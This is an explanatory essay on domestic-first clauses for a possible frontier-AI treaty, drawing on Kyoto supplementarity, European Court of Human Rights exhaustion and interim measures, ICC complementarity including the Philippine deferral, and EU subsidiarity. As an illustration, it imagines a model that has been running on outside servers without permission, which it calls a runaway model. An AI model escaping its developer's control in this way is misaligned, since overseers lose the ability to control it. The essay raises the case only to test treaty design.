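# Domestic-first clauses in international agreements on frontier AI

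## What a domestic-first clause is and why frontier AI raises the question

A domestic-first clause is a treaty rule that gives the state concerned the first chance to deal with a problem. An international body may step in only if the state fails, refuses or cannot cope, using whatever fallback power the treaty gives it, such as an inspection, a ruling or a sanction. Human rights courts follow this pattern, normally hearing a complaint only after the complainant has tried the courts at home. No adopted treaty on artificial intelligence appears to contain an explicit clause of this kind, so the question is whether negotiators should include one in a future agreement.

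Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have used the term in diplomacy since the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where they declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cyberattack. Because the frontier moves, a treaty needs a test for which models count. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, together with demonstrated capability well beyond earlier systems. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Any such threshold becomes outdated as AI develops. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers now also gain capability by using more computing power when a model answers, which a training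 threshold doesn't measure.

The host state is the state with jurisdiction over a frontier AI developer or its data centres. One model can have two host states if the developer has its offices in one country and rents its computers in another, so a clause that lets "the state concerned" act first must specify which one it means. The clause is based on the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough.

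### Few hosts, many exposed

Very few states host frontier AI developers, but their models can cause harm anywhere. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Notable is a wider class than frontier (a much-cited model qualifies, and so does any model that cost over $1 million to train), so frontier development is probably even more concentrated. Stauffacher counts only a handful of actors, in the United States, China and Europe, with the energy, computing power, data, talent and capital to develop frontier models. A small number of models underlies applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people worldwide, and a single flaw can spread through all of these applications at once.

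Frontier AI weakens the usual argument for letting a state act first, which is that the state is closest to the problem, it has the legal power and the facts, and its own people suffer if it does nothing. A developer's host state has the power and can get the facts, but its incentive to act is doubtful, because much of the damage from a lax rule may land abroad while the income from a fast-growing industry stays at home. Bengio and colleagues add that governments may face a trade-off between domestic AI capability and safety measures that slow development, particularly when they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Other states with a great deal to lose from a bad decision may have no authority over the developer.

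### The case for international rules, and what they cost

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four factors that give states a reason to move AI governance to the international level: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. Each has different implications for a clause that delays international governance.

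Cross-border externalities are harms that one country's decisions impose on people in another. They are the strongest objection to domestic-first rules, because the host state gets to act first but does not suffer all the harm if it acts badly. A domestic-first clause can still work in these cases, but only if someone else decides whether the host state has done enough.

Regulatory arbitrage means that firms relocate or restructure to escape strict rules. *AI regulation*, a law-and-economics paper, sets out a simple model of it. A government first decides whether to regulate companies' local conduct. The companies then comply or try to evade the rules, and the government either tolerates some evasion or switches to a regime that reaches across jurisdictions. This sequence is domestic-first, because the cross-border step comes only after companies have exploited the national one. The paper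 calls the model naïve because no player in it can influence the rules of other jurisdictions. Real governments can, and a host state that fears losing a developer to a neighbour has a reason to regulate lightly from the start, so waiting for that state to act first could mean waiting for a weak rule.

Governments also differ in their capacity to regulate AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes this unevenness as a source of systemic vulnerabilities, and Stauffacher notes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator. A government without the staff to evaluate a model cannot act first, even if it is willing. A domestic-first clause therefore needs to allow international intervention when a state is unable to act, as well as when it acts in bad faith. It probably also needs to provide for an offer of help before any harsher measure.

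Interoperability means that national rules fit together. According to Bengio and colleagues, incompatible standards can fragment markets and make safety measures less effective. If every state first builds its own system for testing models or reporting incidents, the international body will start with dozens of incompatible systems, each with an agency that has reasons to defend it.

Across nine policy areas, Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of companies that supply computing power, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They find lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. A single domestic-first rule for all of AI would therefore suit some areas badly. National authorities could keep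 control of privacy with little harm to other countries, but incident monitoring is much harder to leave to them. The four factors describe why states would want to cooperate, but they are not evidence that an international body would do the job well once it had the power.

Cooperation also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list constraints on national sovereignty, the loss of regulatory experimentation, long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values, and less room for each country to fit its rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. The loss of experimentation deserves more weight than it usually gets. Nobody yet knows which safety rules work, and if all states adopt the same untested rule in the same year, they will have no other rule to compare it with and may not find out that it is a bad one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination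 requires attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use open up, but not identical regulation everywhere.

A domestic-first clause protects the host state's freedom to decide, but it does much less for a country that depends on the model and has no say over how the developer tests it. Marwala (2026), in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, warns that continued fragmentation could produce two tiers, with one group of countries and companies controlling the technology and another following rules set by others. Stauffacher separates three claims that governments bundle together as "sovereign AI": control of infrastructure, the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, and the right to set national rules. He thinks control of infrastructure is largely compatible with international coordination and that most of the risk of fragmentation comes from the other two claims. He proposes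 dividing the work by subject, with binding international rules for a few extreme risks and national discretion over deployment, content, data and industrial policy. This approach can be combined with a domestic-first clause, which divides the work by time. A treaty might well apply a domestic-first rule to the few extreme risks, where getting the rule right matters most.

### Rules that resemble a domestic-first clause

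Several other provisions also favour national action, and commentators can easily confuse them. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been running on outside servers without permission, and an international body wants to see the logs.

Under a domestic-first clause, the host state investigates first, and the international body may demand the logs only if the state has missed its deadline, refused to investigate, or investigated badly.

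A competence test applies at an earlier stage. It assigns a task according to which level of government can achieve the aim well enough, as the European Union's subsidiarity rule does for the Union and its member states. If the test assigns runaway models to the international level, the international body can request the logs immediately, without waiting for national authorities to act first.

Saying that states bear primary responsibility gives them the main duty but does not require anyone else to wait. The host state would have to investigate, but the body could ask for the logs the same day. Diplomats like the phrase, perhaps because a government can read it as a promise of non-interference even if its partners do not.

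All of these differ from the political view that a country should pass its own AI law before it negotiates with others, which concerns when to begin talks and binds no one. A government with that view can later sign a treaty with strong, immediate international powers, while one that wants to start talks right away can still insist on a domestic-first clause in the text.

### Five questions for reading a clause

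Clauses of this kind differ so much in their details that the label tells a reader little. Five questions bring out what a given clause does:

1. What must the state do first?
2. Who judges whether it is enough?
3. By when?
4. What may the international body do meanwhile?
5. What follows if the state fails?

A clause that answers all five questions vaguely amounts to a declaration of good intentions. If a clause has a precise duty, an outside judge, a short deadline, interim measures (temporary international steps to prevent irreversible harm) and a real consequence, the state gets the first chance to act and little more. Most clauses fall between these extremes. The questions also depend on one another, since a deadline is useless if no one can tell whether the state has met the duty.

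### The Kyoto Protocol's "supplemental" rule

Climate negotiators tried to write a rule giving priority to domestic action, then argued for years about what it meant. The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) set emission targets for industrialised countries and let them meet those targets partly abroad, by earning credits from projects in other industrialised countries (Article 6) or by buying emission allowances from them (Article 17). Both articles require that this be "supplemental to domestic actions". This rule is related to a domestic-first clause, which requires domestic action to come first in time and limits an international body's power to intervene. The Kyoto rule instead gives domestic action greater weight and limits a state's use of an international market. Both raise the difficulty of establishing whether a state has done enough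 at home.

What, then, did a state have to do? The European Union wanted a number. As Ellerman and Sue Wing (2000), in *Supplementarity*, report, it proposed a "concrete ceiling" at negotiations in Bonn in June 1999. Call a country's annual baseline emissions B, its total allowance for the five-year target period A, and its actual emissions in any one year from 1994 to 2002 E. Its net purchases from abroad could not exceed the higher of two amounts:

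- 5% × (5B + A) ÷ 2
- 50% × (5E − A)

The lower line is half the gap between what the country would emit over five years at a recent rate and what its target allowed. In Ellerman and Sue Wing's projections, the United States would have had to cut 598 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2010, and under the formula it could have bought permits for 169 million of them, or 28%. For the importing countries as a whole, the domestic share was 72% to 77%. The proposal also let a country buy more if it proved, through expert review, that it had made larger cuts at home, which in effect lowered the domestic minimum to half the total cut. If a country was 60 million tonnes over its limit and bought permits for all 60 million, but could prove only 40 million tonnes of domestic cuts, it would presumably have counted as 20 million short.

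The other industrialised countries, in a negotiating bloc known as the Umbrella Group, replied that the text did not need a numerical limit. They argued that every country has some cheap ways to cut emissions and would use them anyway, so none would rely wholly on imports. The US government went further and accused the EU of trying to rewrite the Protocol, according to edie's environmental news report *US criticises EU move to limit emissions trading*. It said negotiators had already debated quantitative limits thoroughly at Kyoto.

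The Umbrella Group's reading was plausible, but it left a lot open. Ellerman and Sue Wing estimated that, with free trade in permits, the United States would have made 53% of its cuts at home under their own emissions forecast. Under a government forecast in which total industrialised-country emissions were only 9% lower, the share would have been 31%. The treaty text gives no way to tell whether trading would still be "supplemental" if only 31% of cuts were made at home.

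Nor would a ceiling have been neutral between states. Ellerman and Sue Wing write the change in country i's total cost as

dTCᵢ = [fᵢ(aᵢ) − p] daᵢ + mᵢ dp

where aᵢ is the amount it cuts at home, fᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of the last tonne, p the permit price and mᵢ the permits it imports. A ceiling forces the country to cut more at home than it would choose, at more than the market price, and the bracketed term measures that loss. But the ceiling also reduces demand for permits, so p falls and the country pays less for those it still buys. In their model, with one uniform ceiling for everyone, the buyers as a group came out ahead at any domestic minimum between 53% and a little over 85%. The sellers, in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, paid for it. The United States was fighting a rule that, at moderate levels, would have saved it money.

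At Marrakesh in November 2001, the parties dropped the proposed number and agreed in the UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001), part of the Marrakesh Accords, that "domestic action shall thus constitute a significant element of the effort" each industrialised country makes to meet its target. They set no percentage or formula. The Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP, 2023) credits the EU with getting the requirement into the Accords but calls it "only weakly formulated". The same wording reappears in UNFCCC Decision 2/CMP.1, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* from Montreal in late 2005.

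The parties were hardly more demanding about who would judge compliance. They asked each country to supply "relevant information" in its reports, for expert teams to review, and they divided disputes between two branches of a compliance committee. The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), the draft before negotiators at Marrakesh, gave the enforcement branch the power to decide whether a country had missed its emission target, broken the reporting rules or lost its eligibility to trade. It sent questions about supplementarity to the facilitative branch, whose job was to advise. That branch's mandate on supplementarity covered the information a country provided on its use of the mechanisms, a much narrower question than whether the country had done enough.

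The Protocol asked for "demonstrable progress" by 2005 but set no date by which domestic action had to reach any particular level. The emission target itself fell due only at the end of a five-year period. A country could trade while its domestic effort was still in doubt, because the parties had made eligibility depend on proper accounting and reporting. Under Decision 15/CP.7, a country could be suspended from trading for failures in accounting or reporting. Suspension would have been the obvious sanction for doing too little at home, but failure on supplementarity led only to advice.

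The flow of information was also poor. The UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017) recounts that in 2007 the committee found that four countries (Canada, Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg) had not submitted national reports with the supplementary information the Protocol required. The committee asked the parties what it should do about late reports, and asked again in 2009. The parties expressed concern and urged the late countries to submit their reports soon, but did not clarify what the committee could do.

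The EU's ceiling would have partly fixed this. Its basic formulas used quantities that governments had already agreed or could observe, so a breach would have been visible. But the exception for countries with larger domestic cuts reintroduced the problem, because a "cut" is measured against what emissions would have been without the policy, which no one can observe. Ellerman and Sue Wing predicted an "ultimately irresolvable duel of competing model projections". A treaty that obliges a host state to reduce the risk from its frontier models by an adequate amount would have the same problem, since the risk without the regulation is just as unobservable. A duty to open an investigation within a fixed number of days, or to give a named authority access to the model, is cruder, but an outsider can check whether the state has met it.

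According to the UNFCCC, the facilitative branch took no action or decision on supplementarity from the start of its work in 2006 to the middle of 2017. Every country may have done a respectable amount at home, as the Umbrella Group had said they would, or some may have fallen short. Because there was no agreed minimum for domestic action, it would have been hard to prove that any country had broken the rule.

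## International courts that wait for national courts

Two international courts can rule that a country has done too little at home, a power the Kyoto parties never gave anyone. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments under the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Each court has to let national authorities deal with a case first, and its own judges decide whether those authorities have done so properly.

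### Exhausting domestic remedies

Article 35 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires complainants to use the available national remedies before they apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court explained in *Akdivar and Others v. Turkey* (1996) that a state should have the chance to put matters right through its own legal system before it has to answer to an international body. Complainants must have raised the same complaint at home, at least in substance, and followed national formalities and deadlines. Someone who files a domestic appeal too late can therefore lose the international case as well.

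The rule presupposes that national remedies work, and in *Akdivar* they did not. On 10 November 1992, during the conflict between the Turkish state and the Kurdish armed group PKK, security forces burned the applicants' houses in the village of Kelekçi. The villagers went to Strasbourg without trying the Turkish courts. The government objected and produced many judgments in which administrative courts had awarded compensation for damage from terrorism and unrest, but it could not point to one that compensated people for property the security forces had deliberately destroyed, or to a prosecution for such an act. The authorities took about two years to collect statements from the villagers, and probably did so only because Strasbourg had sent them the complaint. The judges also considered the risk of reprisals and let the case go ahead.

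The two sides share the burden of proof. A government that wants a case thrown out must first show that an effective remedy existed in practice, that the complainant had access to it, and that it offered reasonable prospects of success. The complainant must then show that they used the remedy or that it was inadequate in the circumstances. If the authorities remained "totally passive" in the face of serious allegations against state agents, the burden returns to the government, which must show how it responded. Most of the burden therefore falls on the government, which holds the records. A frontier AI treaty could copy this by making the host state prove that it has investigated, since outsiders would have little evidence of what happened inside a national agency.

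The exception is narrow. The judges said that mere doubt about a remedy's prospects does not excuse failing to try it, and that only exceptional circumstances had excused the villagers. Even so, a dissenting judge at the European Court of Human Rights thought the villagers should have tried the Turkish courts first. Two years later, the court unanimously upheld the government's objection in *Aytekin v. Turkey* (1998), brought by a woman whose husband had been killed. The court found that the authorities had not been wholly passive, and that their investigation was not so ineffective that going to court would have been pointless. A government can therefore win on this point without solving the case, provided it has made a real start on investigating it.

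Article 35 sets no date by which national courts must finish. Its only deadline applies to the complainant, who must apply to the Strasbourg court within a set time after the final domestic decision. A slow national system can therefore delay international review for a long time before its remedies become so poor that the court will excuse complainants from using them.

### Interim measures under Rule 39

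Rule 39 of the European Court of Human Rights' rules allows judges to order interim measures before national courts have finished if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The Court's *Requests for interim measures* (revised 2024) defines this as harm that nobody could later repair, reverse or adequately compensate, and hardship is not enough. Most successful requests involve a real threat to life or limb, and many concern people whom a government is about to deport or extradite.

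When the Strasbourg court steps in depends on whether the national procedure can itself prevent the harm. It will not step in if a person facing removal can still bring a domestic appeal that would suspend the removal. People should normally apply to the Court straight after the final domestic decision. But if that decision is imminent and the government could enforce it at once, they should apply beforehand, on the condition that the national court rules against them. The Court can also order an interim measure for a limited period to give domestic courts time to consider the case fully. This protects the national court's role, because its ruling would be useless if the person had already left the country.

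A duty judge usually decides alone, and by practice never handles a case against his or her own country. Neither side can appeal, but the government may at any time ask the court to reconsider if it has new information or thinks the measure is no longer necessary.

Özlü (2024) traces this power to 1970, when the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before the Court did, began using interim measures informally in a case that four governments had brought against Greece. The Commission added them to its rules in 1974. The Court treats its interim measures as binding, mainly on the basis of individuals' right to apply to it under Article 34 of the Convention, because a state that deports an applicant during a case leaves that right with very little effect.

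Not all governments have accepted this. Lord Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, criticises the power in his foreword to *Rule 39 and the Rule of Law*, a paper from the British think tank Policy Exchange. He gives the example of a man whom the UK government wanted to send to Rwanda. The man asked the English courts for an injunction and appealed as far as the Supreme Court, which let the removal go ahead because he could challenge the deportation order from Rwanda and would suffer no irreparable damage. The Strasbourg court then stopped the removal. The British judges had considered much the same question that arises under Rule 39, and had answered it differently.

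The exhaustion rule doesn't prevent this, because it lets national courts rule first but still allows Strasbourg to disagree with them. Sumption also writes that Rule 39 allows the Court to "recommend" measures, while the Court insists that states must obey them. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating in the treaty that its court can order such measures and that they are binding.

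Özlü reads the Court's reforms of 2023 and 2024 as a response to the governments' discontent. The judges added the test of imminent and irreparable harm to the text of Rule 39, and they now sign their decisions by name. They still don't have to give detailed reasons, and governments still cannot appeal.

### What Protocol 15 changed

Governments also tried to strengthen the position of national authorities by amending the Convention. Protocol 15, opened for signature in 2013, came into force on 1 August 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 15* (2013), it added a sentence to the preamble giving states the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights, in line with the principle of subsidiarity. The sentence also recognises a "margin of appreciation", which is some latitude in how states apply those rights, subject to the Court's supervision.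 The protocol also cut the time for applying to Strasbourg after the final domestic decision from six months to four. In *Change of time-limit for lodging applications* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights called this a major change for applicants and their lawyers.

Protocol 15 also changed the rule on trivial complaints. Previously, the Court could reject a case because the applicant had suffered no significant disadvantage only if a domestic tribunal had duly considered it. The protocol removed that condition, so the Court can now reject a minor complaint that no domestic tribunal has properly heard. The drafters wanted to keep trivial matters out of the Court, but the change also made the Court's restraint depend less on whether a working national remedy exists.

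In practice these changes seem to have made little difference. A committee of government experts reviewed them in the Council of Europe's *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025). The report drew on a search of 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024, about 3,776 of which mentioned subsidiarity or the margin of appreciation. Mentions peaked in 2014 and 2015, years before the protocol took effect, and declined from 2020. The Court had cited the new preamble text in only about 30 judgments and decisions, and governments had relied on that text once, according to the Court's summaries of the arguments. The committee found no substantial change in how judges apply the exhaustion rule. The condition about domestic tribunals also mattered little while it lasted. Between June 2010 and August 2021 the Court dealt with about 651,000 applications, and the condition was decisive in admitting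 five of them. The Court found a violation in four of the five. The committee could reach no conclusion about the shorter deadline because the Court's registry had no separate count of late applications.

Counting words is a crude way to measure deference, as the committee acknowledges, because judges can defer to a national court without mentioning subsidiarity. They had already developed a more useful form of deference before the protocol took effect. If national courts have examined the facts carefully, applied the Convention's standards and weighed the competing interests, the Strasbourg court requires strong reasons to replace their view with its own. Otherwise, it weighs the interests itself. A state can therefore gain more freedom by doing this work well. In a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, the judges examined whether the authorities had taken specific measures to reduce emissions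 towards internationally agreed objectives, a step the Kyoto compliance committee never reached.

### When the International Criminal Court may take a case

Complementarity, the International Criminal Court's rule that national courts come first, reversed an earlier arrangement. The United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had primacy over national courts and, as Bakare (2024) points out in *Regional complementarity in international criminal law*, could formally ask them to give up a case at any stage. The states negotiating the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, chose complementarity partly to protect sovereignty. Bakare adds the practical reason that states will usually have the best access to evidence and witnesses.

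Under Article 17, the ICC can take a sufficiently serious case if no state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has done so. Lawyers call this absence of proceedings "inactivity", and when it exists the judges don't have to examine a government's motives. If a state is acting, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, the ICC must leave the case alone unless that state is unwilling or unable to act genuinely.

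To find a state unwilling, the judges look for one of three things:

- proceedings, or a decision, meant to shield the person from criminal responsibility
- an unjustified delay that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice
- proceedings that lack independence or impartiality and are, again, inconsistent with such an intent

Inability means that the national judicial system has wholly or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, so that the state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise carry out its proceedings. The drafters had war and state failure in mind, and the wording would transfer badly to frontier AI, because a country may have excellent courts but no public employees who can examine a model.

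Article 18 gives the state its first chance early, before the prosecutor has settled on particular suspects. When the prosecutor opens an investigation on his own initiative or at the request of a member state, he must notify all member states and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. He may do so confidentially, and may hold back details to protect people or evidence. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating, or has investigated, the same kind of crimes. If it asks him to defer, he must do so unless a panel of pre-trial judges authorises him to continue. He can review a deferral after six months, or earlier if the state's willingness or ability to act has changed significantly. Meanwhile he may ask for periodic progress reports, which member states must supply without undue delay.

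The drafters foresaw that evidence might disappear during the wait. While a deferral lasts or a ruling is pending, the prosecutor may ask the judges for permission to take specific steps to preserve evidence. He must show either a unique opportunity to obtain important evidence or a significant risk that it won't be available later. The statute describes this power as exceptional. It allows him to secure a document or record a dying witness's testimony without settling who will eventually run the case. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be an order to keep a model's logs, which would intrude on the host state far less than an inspection.

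Once there is a specific case, a state or the accused can challenge it under Article 19. A state normally gets one challenge, which it must bring at the earliest opportunity and no later than the start of the trial. Its challenge suspends the investigation until the judges rule, but earlier warrants stay valid, and the prosecutor can ask for permission to preserve evidence, finish taking testimony or stop suspects from fleeing. If the state wins, the prosecutor may later ask the judges to reconsider if new facts emerge. This provision is valuable in a domestic-first system because a government could otherwise pretend to pursue a case until it won its challenge, then drop it.

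### The same person and the same conduct

A state's own prosecution can block an ICC case only if the ICC's judges find that it concerns the same person and substantially the same conduct. Suppose the ICC wants a militia leader for recruiting children and his own country has charged him with murder. The murder case is genuine, but it does not block the ICC because it does not cover the recruitment.

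Bachmann and Nwibo (2018), in *Pull and Push*, cite this test as an example of the legal problems with complementarity. They list decisions applying it in cases from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Uganda, Kenya and elsewhere, and note that judges have often used it to reject states' objections. The test gives judges something definite to compare, but it also limits a state's freedom to choose the charges it thinks it can prove.

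Two Libyan cases had different outcomes under these rules. The UN Security Council referred the situation in Libya to the ICC in 2011. Libya relied on Article 19 because the one-month procedure in Article 18 doesn't apply to Security Council referrals. A militia in the town of Zintan was holding Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the country's former ruler, and would not hand him over to the government in Tripoli. In May 2013 the pre-trial judges ruled his case admissible, meaning that the ICC could proceed, because Libya had not shown that its investigation covered the same case and could neither obtain the suspect nor find him a lawyer.

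The government did have custody of Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief. In October 2013 the same judges held his case inadmissible, finding that Libya was investigating the same conduct and was neither unwilling nor unable to proceed. Al-Senussi had no lawyer either, but the judges did not think this had yet made the proceedings impossible. The appeals judges upheld both rulings in 2014.

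So a state can be unable to act in one case and able to act in another, within the same year and after the same uprising. A treaty that certified whole countries as competent or incompetent would miss such differences. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee a fair trial. The test is whether a state is genuinely pursuing a suspect, and a trial can meet that standard while falling well short of fair. In July 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced both men to death, Gaddafi in his absence.

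### The Philippine deferral, month by month

The Philippines used Article 18 to halt an investigation into killings during President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". The country's withdrawal from the ICC had taken effect on 17 March 2019, but the court was looking at alleged crimes committed before that date. The pre-trial judges authorised the investigation on 15 September 2021, according to the Inquirer's *Why the ICC decision is a cause for concern*. Interaksyon's *ICC ruling opens way to investigation on killings in Philippines* (2023) reports that the court suspended it that November at the request of the Philippines, which said it was carrying out its own investigations.

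| Date | Step | Months since suspension |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Investigation suspended | 0 |
| June 2022 | Prosecutor asks the judges to let him resume | 7 |
| 26 January 2023 | Pre-trial judges authorise him to resume | 14 |
| March 2023 | Appeals judges refuse to suspend that decision | 16 |
| 18 July 2023 | Appeals judges uphold it | 20 |

The prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he went back to the judges because the government had not substantiated its request and its own proceedings did not sufficiently mirror the court's investigation (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The pre-trial judges agreed, having found too few "tangible, concrete and progressive investigative steps" (quoted in Fox News, 2023). At this stage the ICC had no list of accused, so the judges compared two investigations rather than two prosecutions.

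The Philippine government appealed and asked the appeals judges to suspend the January decision in the meantime. The Manila Bulletin (2023) reports that the judges refused a month later because they saw no persuasive reason for a suspension. The deferral had delayed the prosecutor by about 14 months, but because of the refusal he did not have to wait another six months for the appeal.

About half of those 14 months passed after Khan told the judges that the national effort was inadequate. The Rome Statute gives a state one month to claim a case and sets the prosecutor's review at six months, but Article 18 sets no deadline for the judges. A domestic-first clause needs an outside judge, but that judge can also become the main source of delay.

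The final vote was three to two. The International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) names Piotr Hofmański, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza and Solomy Balungi Bossa as the majority. The court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) lists two other judges on the bench, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, who presided, and Gocha Lordkipanidze.

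The Philippines had also argued that the ICC lost its jurisdiction when the country left the court. The majority did not settle this because nobody had properly raised the issue before the pre-trial judges, according to remarks by the presiding judge quoted in BusinessWorld's *ICC rejects Philippine plea to defer investigation of deadly war on drugs*. Philippine police arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague. Withdrawal matters for any treaty with a fallback power, because a government that expects to fail the test has an obvious reason to leave before anyone applies it. The treaty therefore has to specify whether obligations and investigations continue after a member leaves.

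### Whether the threat of a case prompts states to act

Supporters of complementarity hope that the ICC can achieve much of its purpose without taking cases. A government that doesn't want foreign judges to try its officials can prevent this by prosecuting them at home. Bakare calls this the "threat-based" side of the system. If the threat works, a domestic-first clause produces more national action than a treaty that leaves everything to the state, because the international body can step in.

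In *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)*, Burke-White calls the threat of prosecution the ICC's most powerful tool for encouraging national trials, citing early evidence from Bosnia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But the threat in Bosnia came from the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had primacy over national courts, so national prosecutors could not keep it out simply by acting first. International pressure may have encouraged their work, but Bosnia doesn't show whether states will prosecute in order to keep an international court out, as the Rome Statute allows.

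The ICC's involvement in Colombia is more relevant. Its prosecutors kept the country under preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation, from 2004 to 2021. Douglass Cassel, a law professor writing in the same collection as Burke-White, describes safeguards that developed between the prosecutors and the Colombian authorities over those years. The examination ended with a cooperation agreement, and the prosecutors can reopen it if necessary. Cassel regards the safeguards as the best example he knows of, but Colombia had a developed judicial system with far more capacity than the ICC. The same pressure on a country with weak courts might have achieved much less.

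Case histories like these make the deterrent claim plausible, but they cannot show how many of the national prosecutions would have happened anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to compare prosecutions before and after the ICC got involved with prosecutions in similar countries where it did not get involved. The comparison would still be difficult, because the ICC gets involved where crimes are grave, and donors, campaigners and new governments are often also pressing for trials in those places.

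The threat also has to be credible. Burke-White counts 17 situations under investigation and more than 50 people indicted, and concedes that the ICC cannot prosecute all the cases before it. He thinks its record of arrests and trials still gives it leverage, since a government cannot be sure that the court will pass over its own officials. This may be enough for a court that tries a few senior suspects, but an AI body whose inspectors could visit only one developer a year would need to choose that developer very well.

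The ICC can combine the threat with help. Under "positive complementarity", it encourages and supports national investigations, for instance by sharing information or expertise. But Bakare reports that the prosecutor's strategy for 2009 to 2012 ruled out direct involvement in capacity building or financial assistance. Instead, the office would encourage development organisations and donors to provide support. States with weak institutions could therefore face a demanding test with no guarantee of the money needed to pass it.

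### Token proceedings

A government that wants to protect its officials can also open a sham investigation. Under the Rome Statute, proceedings meant to shield a suspect do not block the ICC, and under Article 20 neither does a completed national trial held for that purpose. But purpose is hard to prove, especially when the evidence is in the files of the government under suspicion. Delay is easier to observe, and so is a mismatch between the crimes the ICC is investigating and those national prosecutors are pursuing. In the Philippine case, the judges could look at what investigators had done.

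These tests can expose token proceedings only after some time has passed, and delay may be all a government wants. Under Article 18, the prosecutor must defer to a state that requests it unless the judges intervene, so a weak claim can start the same pause as a serious one. Requiring the state to file evidence with its request would help. In an investigation of an AI developer, that might mean naming the investigators, the systems they have examined and the records they have secured. A state could do this within days if it had really begun investigating, but would have little to file otherwise.

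A stricter test also lets the court take cases from governments acting in good faith. Prosecutors choose charges they can prove, and a state may have good reason to convict a commander of robbery when the witnesses to a massacre are too frightened to testify. Under the same-conduct test, the ICC can still take the massacre case. An AI treaty would raise the same difficulty if a host state responded to a runaway model by prosecuting the developer for breaking data protection law. The prosecution might be sincere, but nobody would be investigating how the model escaped.

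## Subsidiarity in the European Union and in its AI Act

The European Union also prefers national action, but its rule does not entitle member states to act first. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may adopt a measure only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve its aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the measure's scale or effects.

### A comparison between levels

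Suppose the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wants all AI developers to report serious incidents in the same way. It has to argue that 27 separate national reporting systems would do worse than one. It can use a government's record as evidence, but it does not have to wait for the 27 countries to set up their own systems and then show that these have failed.

The burden of argument falls on the Union. Under the European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016), every draft law should come with a detailed statement of why the Union can achieve the law's aim better than member states can, backed by qualitative indicators and, wherever possible, numbers. At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, by contrast, most of the burden falls on the national government.

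Article 5(3) applies only where the Union and its members share the power to legislate, as they do for the internal market, the environment and energy. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, member states may legislate in these areas only to the extent that the Union has not. A country that passes the first AI law in Europe therefore controls the subject only until the Union passes its own law, which then prevails wherever the two overlap.

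### Eight weeks for the national parliaments

A national parliament, or either chamber of one, can object to a draft law by sending a "reasoned opinion" within eight weeks of receiving it, explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber where there are two, for a total of 54 across the 27 member states.

If the objections reach one third of the votes (18), known as a "yellow card", whoever proposed the law must review it. For police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters, one quarter (14 votes) is enough. After the review, the proposer can keep, amend or withdraw the draft, and must give reasons.

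A simple majority of the votes produces an "orange card" under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission still wants to go ahead, the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must consider the objection before they finish their first reading. Either can then stop the proposal, the Parliament by a majority of votes cast or the Council by a vote of 55% of its members. No proposal has ever received an orange card.

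Three have received yellow cards:

- In May 2012, 12 of the 40 parliaments and chambers objected to the "Monti II" regulation on strikes and other collective action by workers in cross-border business. The Commission withdrew it, but denied that it had breached subsidiarity.
- In October 2013, 14 chambers in 11 countries objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal, and a group of member states created the office in 2017 without the others.
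- In May 2016, 14 chambers in 11 countries objected to new rules on posted workers, whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The Commission kept this proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

The parliaments stopped one of the three proposals. Even then the Commission conceded no legal point, so the card may have mattered more as a sign of political opposition than as a legal objection. In the posted workers case, the Commission replied that posting is by definition a transnational issue. It could say the same of almost any rule on frontier AI, because a model trained in one country is used in many others. A subsidiarity test would therefore give a reluctant host state little protection.

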